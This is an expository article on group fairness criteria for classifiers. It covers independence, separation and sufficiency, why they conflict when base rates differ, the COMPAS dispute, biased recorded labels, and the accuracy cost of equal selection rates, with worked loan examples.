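# Fairness criteria and biased data: how the link between group and label limits what a classifier can achieve

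## Labels, base rates and the three families of fairness criteria

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies how decision rules learned from data treat different groups of people. Banks use such rules to decide who gets a loan, employers to screen applicants, and US courts to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A rule that sorts people into classes, such as "approve" and "reject", is called a classifier. Much of the field concerns group fairness criteria, which require some statistic of the classifier, such as its approval rate or error rate, to be the same across groups such as men and women.

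Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace these criteria to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of fairness for educational and employment tests. The debate resumed in 2016 over COMPAS, a risk score for defendants. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS marked Black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate. Both findings can be true because they concern different criteria.

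The strength of the correlation between group membership and the outcome greatly affects how many fairness criteria a classifier can meet and how much accuracy it loses by meeting them. The correlation may reflect a real difference between the groups, but it may also come from how people labelled or collected the data.

### Groups, labels, scores and decisions

A classification dataset contains each person's features X (income, credit history and so on) and label Y, the outcome that the classifier has to predict. The label here is either 1 (positive) or 0 (negative). Each person also belongs to a group G, either A or B, according to a sensitive attribute such as sex or race. From the features the classifier computes a score S between 0 and 1, with higher scores for people more likely to have a positive label. The decision Ŷ is 1 if the score exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise.

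A positive label can stand for an undesirable outcome. In criminal justice it is usually a new arrest, and models of loan default often treat default as the positive class. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023), in the textbook chapter *Classification*, call this a frequent source of confusion, since it swaps the meanings of false positives and false negatives. In the loan examples below, a positive label means the applicant is creditworthy and a positive decision means approval.

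Four rates describe the decisions within a group:

- The selection rate, P(Ŷ=1), is the share of the group that receives a positive decision.
- The true positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1), is the share of people with a positive label who receive a positive decision.
- The false positive rate, P(Ŷ=1 | Y=0), is the share of people with a negative label who receive a positive decision.
- The positive predictive value, P(Y=1 | Ŷ=1), is the share of positive decisions that are correct.

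*Fairness Metrics* (Garg, Villasenor and Foggo, 2020) gives an example with 60 loan applicants in an "orange" group and 40 in a "blue" group. The counts below come from that paper, and the rates follow from them.

| | Orange group | Blue group |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 60 | 40 |
| Would repay | 40 | 20 |
| Would repay, and the model predicts repayment | 28 | 8 |
| Would default, but the model predicts repayment | 8 | 4 |
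| Selection rate | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| False positive rate | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.78 | 0.67 |

Deleting the sensitive attribute from the features would not necessarily remove these differences, because many features correlate slightly with the group and a classifier can combine them. One website in a browsing history is a weak predictor of a person's sex, but Barocas and colleagues note that a whole history can predict it much more accurately. The criteria therefore apply to the classifier's output, regardless of which features it uses.

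### Base rates and the group–label correlation

A group's base rate is the share of its members who have the positive label, written p_A = P(Y=1 | G=A) for group A and p_B = P(Y=1 | G=B) for group B. The base-rate gap, p_A − p_B, is zero exactly when label and group are statistically independent.

Some authors describe the same link with a correlation coefficient. Roh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Fair Training under Correlation Shifts*, use Pearson's coefficient, which for a binary label and a binary group is

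ρ = ( P(Y=1, G=A) · P(Y=0, G=B) − P(Y=1, G=B) · P(Y=0, G=A) ) / √( P(Y=1) · P(Y=0) · P(G=A) · P(G=B) )

To see how this relates to the gap, write q for the share of the population in Group A and π for the overall share of positive labels. Then P(Y=1, G=A) = q·p_A and P(Y=0, G=B) = (1−q)(1−p_B), and the other two joint probabilities split in the same way. The numerator becomes

q(1−q) · ( p_A(1−p_B) − p_B(1−p_A) ) = q(1−q) · (p_A − p_B)

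because the two products p_A·p_B cancel. Dividing by the denominator leaves

ρ = (p_A − p_B) · √( q(1−q) / (π(1−π)) )

If q and π stay fixed, the square root is a constant and the correlation is proportional to the gap, as Roh and colleagues prove. If they change, the correlation can differ even when the gap is the same. For example, with groups of equal size, base rates of 0.6 and 0.4 have a gap of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.20, while base rates of 0.2 and 0 have the same gap but a correlation of 0.33. Correlations can therefore be used to compare the gaps in two datasets only if the overall shares match.

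### Independence, separation and sufficiency

Researchers have proposed dozens of group criteria. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to three families, according to the quantity that has to be equal.

**Independence** requires the score to have the same distribution in every group, written S ⊥ G. For decisions, this means equal selection rates, P(Ŷ=1 | G=A) = P(Ŷ=1 | G=B), usually called demographic parity or statistical parity. The selection rates of 0.60 for orange applicants and 0.30 for blue applicants violate it. In *Group Fairness Metrics*, Weerts connects the criterion with allocation harm, in which decisions give one group less of something, such as jobs or loans.

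Checking independence requires only the decisions and the groups, not the labels, which is useful where nobody trusts the labels. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) point out in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* that a lender could satisfy independence by accepting qualified applicants in one group and unqualified ones in the other, as long as the acceptance rates matched. This could happen without ill will, because the lender has little data on the second group. The applicants it selected carelessly would then perform worse and give that group a bad track record. Hardt and colleagues also object that when base rates differ, independence rules out even a classifier that predicts every label correctly.

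**Separation** answers these objections by comparing only people who have the same label. Among them, the score must have the same distribution in every group, written S ⊥ G | Y. For decisions, this means equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates across groups, a condition that Hardt and colleagues named equalized odds. The harm it addresses is that mistakes fall more heavily on one group, for instance when a lender rejects creditworthy applicants from one group more often than from the other. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use a weaker condition for scores, which they call balance for the positive and the negative class. It requires only that the average score among people with the same label be equal across groups.

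Each half of separation can also serve as a criterion on its own. Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, so that people who would repay a loan have the same chance of getting one regardless of group. It does not constrain how people who would default are treated. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) calls equal false positive rates predictive equality. Equal opportunity has a rough counterpart in American credit law. According to *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, 2022), higher courts generally expect plaintiffs to compare approval rates among qualified applicants, and a comparison of all applicants is usually insufficient.

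Checking separation requires labels, which is an obstacle in lending because a lender does not observe whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

**Sufficiency** reverses the roles of score and label. Among people with the same score, the chance of a positive label must not depend on the group (Y ⊥ G | S). This too requires labels. Its best-known form is calibration within groups, where a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a positive label in each group. The two requirements are nearly the same, because if a score satisfies sufficiency, replacing each score value with the share of positive labels among the people who have it makes the score calibrated within groups. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that if a score of 0.7 meant a higher chance of a positive label in one group than in the other, a decision-maker would have a clear incentive to treat people with equal scores differently.

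For yes-or-no decisions, sufficiency requires equal positive predictive values and equal negative predictive values (the share of negative decisions that are correct). Predictive parity usually means only equal positive predictive values, though Garg and colleagues note that some authors use the name for both conditions. The positive predictive values for the orange and blue groups are 0.78 and 0.67, so the decisions satisfy neither predictive parity nor sufficiency. A score that is calibrated within groups can still yield unequal predictive values after a threshold is applied, so it matters whether a claim of sufficiency is about the score or the decision.

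Each of the three criteria can hold on its own. A constant score satisfies independence, and a score that always equals the label satisfies separation and sufficiency. But when base rates differ between groups, the criteria conflict for any useful but imperfect score.

All three families of criteria depend only on the joint distribution of group, label and score or decision. When everything is binary, this distribution consists of eight numbers, one for each combination of values. This makes the criteria easy to check, but Barocas and colleagues stress that the distribution leaves out the mechanism behind a disparity. The same eight numbers can arise from an unequal society, a prejudiced decision-maker or faulty labels.

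### True labels and recorded labels

The definitions above treat Y as directly observable, but often it is not. Creditworthiness is what Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, would call an unobservable construct, an abstraction that can be measured only through observable data and a set of assumptions. In a Federal Reserve dataset on credit scores from 2003, the proxy was whether, within a certain period, a person had been at least 90 days late on one or more accounts or had acquired a public record item or a new collection account. The outcome is even harder to measure in hiring. As Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) describe in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, "success" in a job is ambiguous and employers typically observe it only for the people they hired, so developers often train models on past hiring decisions or evaluators' ratings instead.

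It therefore helps to distinguish the true label from the recorded one. The true label Y is the outcome or quality to be predicted, free of error and prejudice. The recorded label Ỹ is the one in the dataset, and *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) models it as a biased and noisy proxy for the unobserved Y. Label bias means that the two differ at rates that depend on the group. Even a dataset whose labels are all correct can mislead through selection bias, which means that people enter the data at rates that depend on both group and label. Every rate and criterion that uses a label has one version for Y and another for Ỹ, and a classifier may satisfy a criterion for one label and violate it for the other.

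The true label Y often cannot be observed, so claims about it tend to rest on assumptions. Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) study two of these in *How to be fair?*. The equal-base-rates assumption is that the true label is independent of the group, Y ⊥ G. The groups may still differ in their features. In their example, men might prefer football and women volleyball, while both groups have the same share of sports enthusiasts. The equal-treatment assumption is that the true label is independent of the group given the other features, Y ⊥ G | X. Two job candidates with the same past experience then have the same chance of a positive label whatever their race, but base rates can differ if experience is unevenly distributed between groups. Neither assumption implies the other, and the recorded labels alone do not establish either.

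### The Bayes-optimal classifier

To measure how much a fairness criterion reduces accuracy, we need a benchmark. The usual one is the Bayes-optimal classifier, which has the lowest possible error on a given distribution. Let r(x) = P(Y=1 | X=x) be the probability that a person with features x has a positive label. A positive decision for such a person is wrong with probability 1 − r(x), and a negative decision is wrong with probability r(x). The error is therefore smallest if the classifier makes a positive decision exactly when r(x) exceeds 1/2.

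The threshold of 1/2 applies when both kinds of mistake are equally bad. In a lending example, Barocas and colleagues suppose that a bad loan costs six times what a good one earns. The lender should then approve only if r(x) is greater than 6 × (1 − r(x)), which puts the threshold at 6/7, or about 0.86.

Even an optimal classifier can make mistakes, because people with identical features can have different labels, and a classifier that sees only those features cannot tell them apart. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, model this by letting each person's true label differ from the optimal classifier's prediction with some probability η. If η is 0.1, the optimal classifier is wrong about one person in ten. Which classifier is optimal also depends on the label, so the classifier with the lowest error on Ỹ may be far from the best one for Y.

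### A population of loan applicants

The calculations that follow use an invented population. One thousand people in Group A and one thousand in Group B apply for a loan, and 500 in each group are truly creditworthy. The records are accurate for everyone in Group A. In Group B, they wrongly list 200 of the 500 creditworthy applicants as not creditworthy and are accurate for everyone else.

| | Group A | Group B |
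|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Truly creditworthy (Y=1) | 500 | 500 |
| Recorded as creditworthy (Ỹ=1) | 500 | 300 |
| True base rate | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Recorded base rate | 0.5 | 0.3 |

With true labels, the gap and the correlation are both zero. With recorded labels, the gap is 0.2. Of all 2,000 applicants, 800 have a positive recorded label, so π is 0.4. Since q is 0.5, the correlation is 0.2 × √(0.25 / 0.24), or about 0.20.

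An analyst who knows only each applicant's group and recorded label cannot distinguish this population from one in which the records are accurate and only 300 members of Group B are creditworthy. Two questions remain. The first is the mathematical question of which criteria a classifier can satisfy together, and how much accuracy it must give up, given a gap of 0.2 in whichever label is used. The second is what such a gap means for fairness and accuracy when it comes from the data rather than from a difference between the applicants.

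## Why the criteria conflict when base rates differ

### The COMPAS dispute

The 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a risk score for criminal defendants, is the standard case in which decisions roughly meet one fairness criterion and clearly fail another. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the data. Through a public records request, reporters obtained the scores of 18,610 people whom Broward County, Florida, assessed in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 assessed before trial. The software labels scores of 1 to 4 as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high, and the reporters counted medium and high together as "higher risk". They checked whether each defendant was arrested again within two years.

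In the table below, a positive label means a new arrest and a positive decision means a higher-risk mark. The counts come from ProPublica, and the rates are calculated from them.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest, marked higher risk | 1,369 | 505 |
| New arrest, marked low risk | 532 | 461 |
| No new arrest, marked higher risk | 805 | 349 |
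| No new arrest, marked low risk | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Selection rate | 0.59 | 0.35 |
| True positive rate | 0.72 | 0.52 |
| False positive rate | 0.45 | 0.23 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.63 | 0.59 |

ProPublica based its charge of bias on the error rates. Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS marked 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those with a new arrest, it marked 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk. Separation fails because both error rates differ by group. Counting only scores of 8 to 10 as higher risk did not remove the disparity, since Black defendants were then three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely marked as high risk.

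Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* reanalysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It defended the score on the basis of predictive parity, since a higher-risk mark was followed by a new arrest at similar rates for Black defendants (63%) and white defendants (59%). Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) checked both positions across the possible cutoffs. The score was approximately calibrated by race, and it satisfied predictive parity at high-risk cutoffs of 4 or above. Error rates differed by race at every cutoff, including the 7 that some of ProPublica's critics preferred.

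The defence applies only to race. According to ProPublica, 47.5% of women rated high risk reoffended within two years, compared with 61.2% of men with the same rating. Sufficiency therefore fails when the groups are men and women.

*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) also finds that a mistake in the data's cutoff on screening dates raised the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity that ProPublica reported remains. All these figures also use a new arrest as the label, and an arrest is an imperfect record of whether someone committed a crime.

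Unequal error rates matter to defendants when a high-risk mark brings a harsher penalty. Chouldechova considers a policy under which everyone marked high risk receives the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Among people who would not reoffend, the two groups' average penalties then differ by the gap in false positive rates times the difference between the maximum and minimum penalties. If those penalties were three years and one year, the false positive rates in the table imply that Black defendants who would not reoffend would serve about five months longer on average than their white counterparts.

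### Chouldechova's formula

Could Northpointe have repaired the error rates and kept the predictive values? Chouldechova shows that it could not, using a formula that follows from counting. In a group with base rate p, true positives make up a share p · TPR of the group and false positives a share (1 − p) · FPR, where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates. The ratio of false to true positives equals (1 − PPV) / PPV, where PPV is the positive predictive value, so

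(1 − PPV) / PPV = (1 − p) · FPR / (p · TPR)

Solving for the false positive rate, and writing FNR for the false negative rate 1 − TPR, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) · (1 − PPV)/PPV · (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and FNR, the ratio of their false positive rates must equal the ratio of their base-rate odds, p/(1 − p). These odds are 1.06 for Black defendants and 0.65 for white defendants, a ratio of 1.63.

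Suppose a score had the same positive predictive value (0.61) and false negative rate (0.37) in both groups, matching the figures ProPublica reports for all defendants together. The formula then gives false positive rates of 0.42 for Black defendants and 0.26 for white defendants. Any score with these values in both groups would therefore produce a gap of about 16 percentage points on these data, which is most of the actual gap of 21.

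### One identity behind the conflicts

The formula concerns one pair of criteria. Matsui Smola and Smola derive all three pairwise conflicts from the law of total expectation, by which the average of a group is the weighted average of its parts. Take any threshold on the score. A group's selection rate is a mixture of its true and false positive rates:

selection rate = p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR

Write this for Group A and Group B, subtract, and collect terms:

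gap in selection rates = p_A · (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A) · (FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B) · (TPR_B − FPR_B)

The left side is the violation of independence. The first two terms on the right are the violations of separation among positives and among negatives. The last term is the base-rate gap times the predictive signal, TPR_B − FPR_B. This signal is how much more often people with a positive label score above the threshold than people with a negative label. It is 0 when the classifier's predictions are unrelated to the label and 1 when they are perfect. The same equation holds for the whole distribution of scores, with each rate replaced by the corresponding distribution.

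With Black defendants as Group A and white defendants as Group B, the gap in selection rates in the COMPAS table is 24 percentage points. Unequal treatment of people with a new arrest contributes 10.2 points and unequal treatment of people without one contributes 10.4. The remaining 3.5 come from the base-rate gap of 0.12 times a signal of 0.29. (The parts add up to slightly more than 24 because of rounding.)

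The identity is arithmetic, so it holds for any labels used to compute the rates. The base-rate gap in it is the gap in those labels, whether they are the recorded labels or the true ones.

### Independence with separation

Suppose a score satisfies both independence and separation. The left side of the identity is zero, and so are the two separation terms. What remains is

(p_A − p_B) · (TPR_B − FPR_B) = 0

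If the base rates differ, a score can satisfy both independence and separation only if its true and false positive rates are equal at every threshold. In Group B, people with positive and negative labels then have the same distribution of scores, and by separation the same is true in Group A, so the score carries no information about the label. Barocas and colleagues identified this incompatibility in their textbook.

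Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*, illustrate the result with a hypothetical bank that preselects mortgage applicants. Of 6,000 experienced workers, 2,000 repay on time. Of 2,000 young workers, 200 do. The base rates are 0.33 and 0.10. They compare three classifiers:

| | TPR, experienced / young | FPR, experienced / young | Selection rate, experienced / young |
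|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier 1 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.30 |
| Classifier 2 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.30 / 0.30 | 0.43 / 0.34 |
| Classifier 3 | 0.70 / 0.70 | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.30 / 0.30 |

Only Classifier 1 satisfies both criteria, but it is no better than chance, since it approves 30% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would not. Classifier 2 predicts repayment and satisfies separation, but selects experienced workers at a higher rate than young applicants. Classifier 3 equalises the selection rates by wrongly approving young applicants about two and a half times as often as experienced ones.

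For a fixed selection rate q, a group's possible pairs of TPR and FPR lie on the line TPR = (1 − 1/p) · FPR + q/p. The slope depends on the base rate p, and is −2 for the experienced workers and −9 for the young ones. Because the slopes differ, the two lines cross only once, at TPR = FPR = q, which is the lottery.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights has an assessment framework for profiling that tests whether each group's share of the people selected matches its share of the population. Bargh and colleagues prove that this test is equivalent to independence, and recommend examining the base rates before relying on it.

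The proof works only for a binary label. Suppose there are three possible labels, whose shares in Group A exceed those in Group B by 0.2, −0.1 and −0.1, and a classifier selects people with these labels at rates of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 in both groups. Separation holds because these rates are the same in both groups. Independence also holds because the difference between the groups' overall selection rates is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0. The decisions are still informative about the label because the selection rate varies with it.

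For binary labels, the result also limits fair representation learning, a family of methods that transform the features so that any model built on them will be fair. Matsui Smola and Smola apply the same argument to the transformed features. If these satisfy both independence and separation while base rates differ, no model can use them to predict the label.

### Separation with sufficiency

This is the pair at issue in the COMPAS dispute. Let f(s) be the share of positive labels among people with score s. Under sufficiency f is the same function in both groups, and its average over a group equals the group's base rate. Under separation, the average of f among people with positive labels is the same number m₁ in both groups, and among people with negative labels the same number m₀. For each group, therefore,

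p = p · m₁ + (1 − p) · m₀

Subtracting the equation for Group B from the one for Group A gives

p_A − p_B = (p_A − p_B) · (m₁ − m₀)

If the base rates differ, m₁ − m₀ must equal 1. Both are averages of numbers between 0 and 1, so m₁ = 1 and m₀ = 0. This means that no one with a positive label has the same score as anyone with a negative label, so both criteria can hold only if prediction is perfect.

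Kleinberg and colleagues proved the best-known version in 2016. Their theorem combines calibration within groups with balance for the positive and the negative class instead of full separation. The proof above covers it, since a calibrated score has f(s) = s, which makes m₁ and m₀ average scores. Their model assumes that the decision-maker knows the exact share of positive labels for every combination of features, so more data or better estimation would not remove the conflict. The theorem also applies to scores that human judges assign.

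Barocas and colleagues prove the incompatibility assuming that every combination of group, score and label occurs, which excludes perfect scores. Matsui Smola and Smola show that perfect scores are the only exception.

For yes-or-no decisions, predictive parity is weaker than sufficiency, so it is compatible with equal error rates in slightly more cases. If both groups have the same TPR, FPR and PPV but different base rates, Chouldechova's formula can hold only if there are no true positives or no false positives. For example, a cautious lender could approve half of the creditworthy applicants in each group and nobody else, which would give a PPV of 1 in both groups. With base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, however, the share of rejections that are correct would be 0.67 in one group and 0.82 in the other, so sufficiency would still fail.

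*An Impossibility Theorem for Base Rate Tracking and Equalised Odds* (Stewart, Eva and colleagues, 2024) examines whether base rate tracking, a weaker requirement than calibration, would avoid the conflict. Base rate tracking requires the difference between a group's average score and its base rate to be the same in every group, so that average scores differ between groups only as much as the base rates do. Calibration implies base rate tracking, because a calibrated score has an average equal to the base rate, but base rate tracking does not imply calibration. In one of the paper's examples, two groups have base rates of 2/3 and 1/3. Everyone in the first group receives a score of 5/6, and everyone in the second receives 1/2. Both averages are too high by 1/6, so the scores track the base rates without being calibrated.

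The conflict remains. Let f₊ be the average score among people with negative labels, and f₋ the average shortfall from 1 among people with positive labels. By the law of total expectation,

average score − base rate = f₊ − p · (f₊ + f₋)

Base rate tracking makes the difference between average score and base rate equal across groups, and separation makes f₊ and f₋ each equal across groups. Together, these imply (p_A − p_B) · (f₊ + f₋) = 0, so either the base rates are equal or the score makes no errors. Stewart and colleagues get the same result using the ratio of average score to base rate instead of the difference. They suggest that these results bear more directly on fairness than the calibration theorem does, since one can read calibration as partly a demand for accuracy.

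### Independence with sufficiency

Under sufficiency, the average of f(S) in each group is the group's base rate. Under independence, the score has the same distribution in both groups, so the averages of f(S) are equal. A score can therefore satisfy both criteria only if the groups have equal base rates.

When base rates differ, no score satisfies both independence and sufficiency, not even a constant or perfect one. A constant score satisfies independence but violates sufficiency, because the share of positive labels at that score is p_A in Group A and p_B in Group B. A perfect score satisfies sufficiency but violates independence, because its average differs between the groups by the base-rate gap.

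### The loan applicants

In the invented population of loan applicants, the recorded base rates are 0.5 in one group and 0.3 in the other. Suppose a lender's classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, measured against the recorded labels.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as creditworthy, approved | 400 of 500 | 240 of 300 |
| Recorded as not creditworthy, approved | 100 of 500 | 140 of 700 |
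| Selection rate | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.80 | 0.63 |

Separation holds for the recorded label, and the other two criteria fail. As the identity requires, the gap in selection rates is 0.12, which is the base-rate gap of 0.2 times the signal of 0.6. The decisions also violate base rate tracking, because the lender approves Group A at exactly its recorded base rate and Group B at 8 percentage points above its own.

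Suppose the lender wants to equalise the selection rates and keep the true positive rate at 0.8. It must then approve 500 people in Group B, of whom 260 have a negative recorded label. Group B's false positive rate rises to 0.37 and its predictive value falls to 0.48.

Equal predictive values would instead allow only 60 approvals among people in Group B with a negative recorded label. This lowers the group's false positive rate to 0.09 and widens the gap in selection rates from 0.12 to 0.20. In this example, moving closer to one of these criteria means moving further from the other.

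### How the conflict grows with the gap

Exact equality is rare in practice, so it matters how much inequality a useful classifier must allow. For independence with separation, Roh and colleagues prove a simple bound. If the selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates each differ between groups by at most ε, then

|p_A − p_B| · |TPR − FPR| ≤ 2ε

in either group. The identity explains the factor of 2. The gap in selection rates contributes at most ε, and the two separation terms together contribute at most another ε, because their weights add up to 1.

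For the loan applicants, the base-rate gap is 0.2, so keeping a signal of 0.6 requires an ε of at least 0.06. The lender can reach this minimum by leaving Group B's rates unchanged and lowering Group A's to a TPR of 0.74 and an FPR of 0.14. The selection rates are then 0.44 for Group A and 0.38 for Group B, and the gaps in TPR, FPR and selection rate all equal 0.06.

In simulations with many synthetic classifiers, Roh and colleagues found that better combinations of accuracy and fairness were possible when the correlation between group and label was low than when it was high. This held both for independence alone and for independence together with separation.

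Matsui Smola and Smola measure total unfairness as the gap in selection rates plus the larger of the gaps in true positive rate and false positive rate. This total must be at least the base-rate gap times the signal. The greatest possible signal increases linearly with unfairness, and it increases faster when the base rates are closer.

A classifier can reach any point on the line up to the largest signal that decisions satisfying separation can have. It does this by starting from decisions that satisfy separation and replacing them with a constant decision for a random fraction of people. If the lender automatically rejects a random half of all applicants, its true and false positive rates halve to 0.4 and 0.1, the gap in selection rates halves to 0.06, and the signal halves to 0.3. Beyond the limit, more signal requires violating separation, and the achievable frontier bends below the line.

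To compute the frontier on real data, they first estimate each person's probability of a positive label. In each group, they then draw the threshold at random from a chosen set of probabilities. All the rates are linear in these probabilities, so a linear program can find the greatest signal for each level of unfairness. They ran it on three datasets, with ten random splits of each:

| Dataset and groups | Label | Base-rate gap | Greatest signal under separation |
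|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, men and women | Income above $50,000 | 0.199 | 0.633 |
| COMPAS, Black and white defendants | New offence within two years | 0.132 | 0.306 |
| ACS, white and non-white Californians | Income | 0.086 | 0.636 |

In all 30 cases, the greatest signal under separation equalled the best signal that any threshold achieved in the group that was harder to predict. Only the easier group therefore lost signal under separation. On Adult, that group's best threshold reached a signal of 0.730 without separation.

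No method lies above the line, but this follows from algebra and is not evidence for the theorem. The informative test is whether rules fitted to one part of the data stay close to the line on another part. On held-out data, the rules' unfairness was 1.09 times the theoretical minimum on Adult and 1.005 times on ACS. It was 1.87 times the minimum on COMPAS, but that dataset is small, and the test would have passed a rule with about 2.4 times the minimum. Three methods of fair representation learning mostly fell well below the line, so they lost more signal than the theorem requires.

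Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can approximately satisfy their versions of separation and sufficiency only if prediction is approximately perfect or the base rates are approximately equal. Matsui Smola and Smola give an explicit bound for calibrated scores. They consider the gap between the groups' average scores among positives and the same gap among negatives. A weighted average of these two gaps must be at least the base-rate gap times the average distance between score and label. If the base-rate gap is 0.2 and the average distance is 0.3, the weighted average must be at least 0.06.

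Better prediction reduces the conflict between separation and sufficiency but worsens the one between independence and separation. The conflict between independence and sufficiency does not depend on the quality of prediction, because the average of a calibrated score must differ between groups by the full base-rate gap, however well the score predicts.

### The conflict in bits

Information theory gives another way to add up the violations. Mutual information, written I, measures in bits how much information one variable gives about another, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. Independence holds exactly when I(S;G) is zero, separation when I(S;G|Y) is zero, and sufficiency when I(Y;G|S) is zero. I(Y;G) measures the link between label and group, and it is zero when base rates are equal.

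The chain rule allows two ways of splitting the information that score and label together carry about the group. Setting them equal gives

I(S;G) + I(Y;G|S) = I(Y;G) + I(S;G|Y)

The violations of independence and sufficiency add up to I(Y;G), the mutual information between label and group, plus the violation of separation. Their sum is therefore at least I(Y;G), so both can be zero only if base rates are equal. If separation holds exactly, their sum equals I(Y;G).

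Applied to the yes-or-no decisions in the two examples, the identity gives these values, rounded to thousandths of a bit:

| | Loan applicants, recorded labels | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|
| Link between label and group, I(Y;G) | 0.030 | 0.010 |
| Violation of separation | 0 | 0.032 |
| Violation of independence | 0.011 | 0.040 |
| Violation of sufficiency | 0.020 | 0.002 |

The lender's decisions satisfy separation but violate sufficiency by an amount equal to about two thirds of the link between label and group. COMPAS nearly satisfies sufficiency but violates separation and independence, each by more than the link between label and group.

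If independence and separation both hold, the information identity yields only I(Y;G|S) = I(Y;G). Ruling out an informative score also requires the label to be binary, so the identity does not by itself replace the earlier proofs.

### Ways around the conflict

If both groups had a base rate of 0.5, the lender's true positive rate of 0.8 and false positive rate of 0.2 would give each group a selection rate of 0.50 and a predictive value of 0.80, so all three criteria would hold. In the invented population, the true base rates are equal, so the theorems allow a classifier to satisfy all three criteria for the true label, and the conflict arises only for the recorded label.

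A classifier that satisfied all three could still treat the groups differently in some respect. Matsui Smola and Smola show that if the groups' features have different distributions, a classifier that satisfies any finite list of criteria of this kind will fail some other one. This holds even when base rates are equal.

**Perfect prediction.** A classifier that makes no mistakes escapes only the conflict between separation and sufficiency.

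The theorems concern full separation and full sufficiency, but a classifier can satisfy some parts of both. mathbabe's *Two out of three “fairness” criteria can be satisfied* (2017) points out that any two of calibration, equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates are possible together. Equal opportunity is also compatible with predictive parity. If the lender's false positive rate is 0.20 in Group A and 0.09 in Group B, it can achieve both with a TPR and a PPV of 0.8 in each group.

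That requires a classifier accurate enough to reach a false positive rate of 0.09 in Group B. If the features do not allow it, the lender can match the predictive values at 0.63 by making worse decisions in Group A, raising its false positive rate to 0.47. In both cases, applicants with a negative recorded label have a better chance of a loan in Group A.

Stewart and colleagues point to a proposal by Reich and Vijaykumar to require calibration for the score and equal error rates only for the decisions based on it. A lender could then give loan officers a score that means the same thing in both groups and make decisions with equal error rates. The theorems still apply to the decisions, however. If the base rates differ and the lender makes both correct and mistaken approvals, approved applicants will be more likely to be creditworthy in one group than in the other.

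## What equal selection rates cost in accuracy

When base rates differ between groups, a perfect classifier satisfies separation and sufficiency but violates independence. Independence is therefore the only one of the three criteria that forces errors whenever base rates differ, and the accuracy lost under it depends most directly on the size of that difference.

If the recorded labels are biased, the measured loss of accuracy from equal selection rates is a loss of agreement with those labels, which may differ from the loss of accuracy on the true labels.

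### A lower bound on the error

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that under independence the error rates of the two groups add up to at least the base-rate gap:

error_A + error_B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

The proof takes a few lines. Let s be the selection rate that both groups share. A group's error rate is its share of false negatives plus its share of false positives. The difference p − s is the share of false negatives minus the share of false positives, so the error rate is at least |p − s|. Adding the two groups gives

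error_A + error_B ≥ |p_A − s| + |p_B − s| ≥ |p_A − p_B|

where the last step is the triangle inequality. It follows that at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. With the loan applicants' recorded base rates of 0.5 and 0.3, any lender with equal selection rates is wrong about at least 10% of one group.

The bound is tight when the shared selection rate s lies between the base rates and the classifier makes only one kind of mistake in each group. Suppose a lender could predict the recorded labels perfectly and approved 400 of the 1,000 applicants in each group. It would reject 100 applicants in Group A with a positive label and approve 100 in Group B with a negative one, for an error rate of 0.1 in each group. Zhao and Gordon give the extreme case, in which the label coincides with the group and the gap between the base rates is 1. A classifier that approves everyone is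 then right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other.

If the selection rates are only roughly equal, the bound falls by the remaining difference between them. A perfect classifier's selection rates differ by the base-rate gap, so its bound is zero. Zhao, Coston and colleagues (2019) use this in *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* to show that the bound disappears under separation, which lowers accuracy for other reasons.

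The bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups. *Fair and Optimal Classification via Post-Processing* (Xian, Yin and Zhao, 2022) gives a formula for the lowest overall error under independence when perfect prediction is possible. For two groups and a binary label, this error is the gap in base rates times the smaller group's share of the population. A classifier can reach this minimum by making all its mistakes in the smaller group. With a gap of 0.2 and a minority that makes up 5% of the population, the overall error is only 1%, but the classifier is wrong about 20% of the minority.

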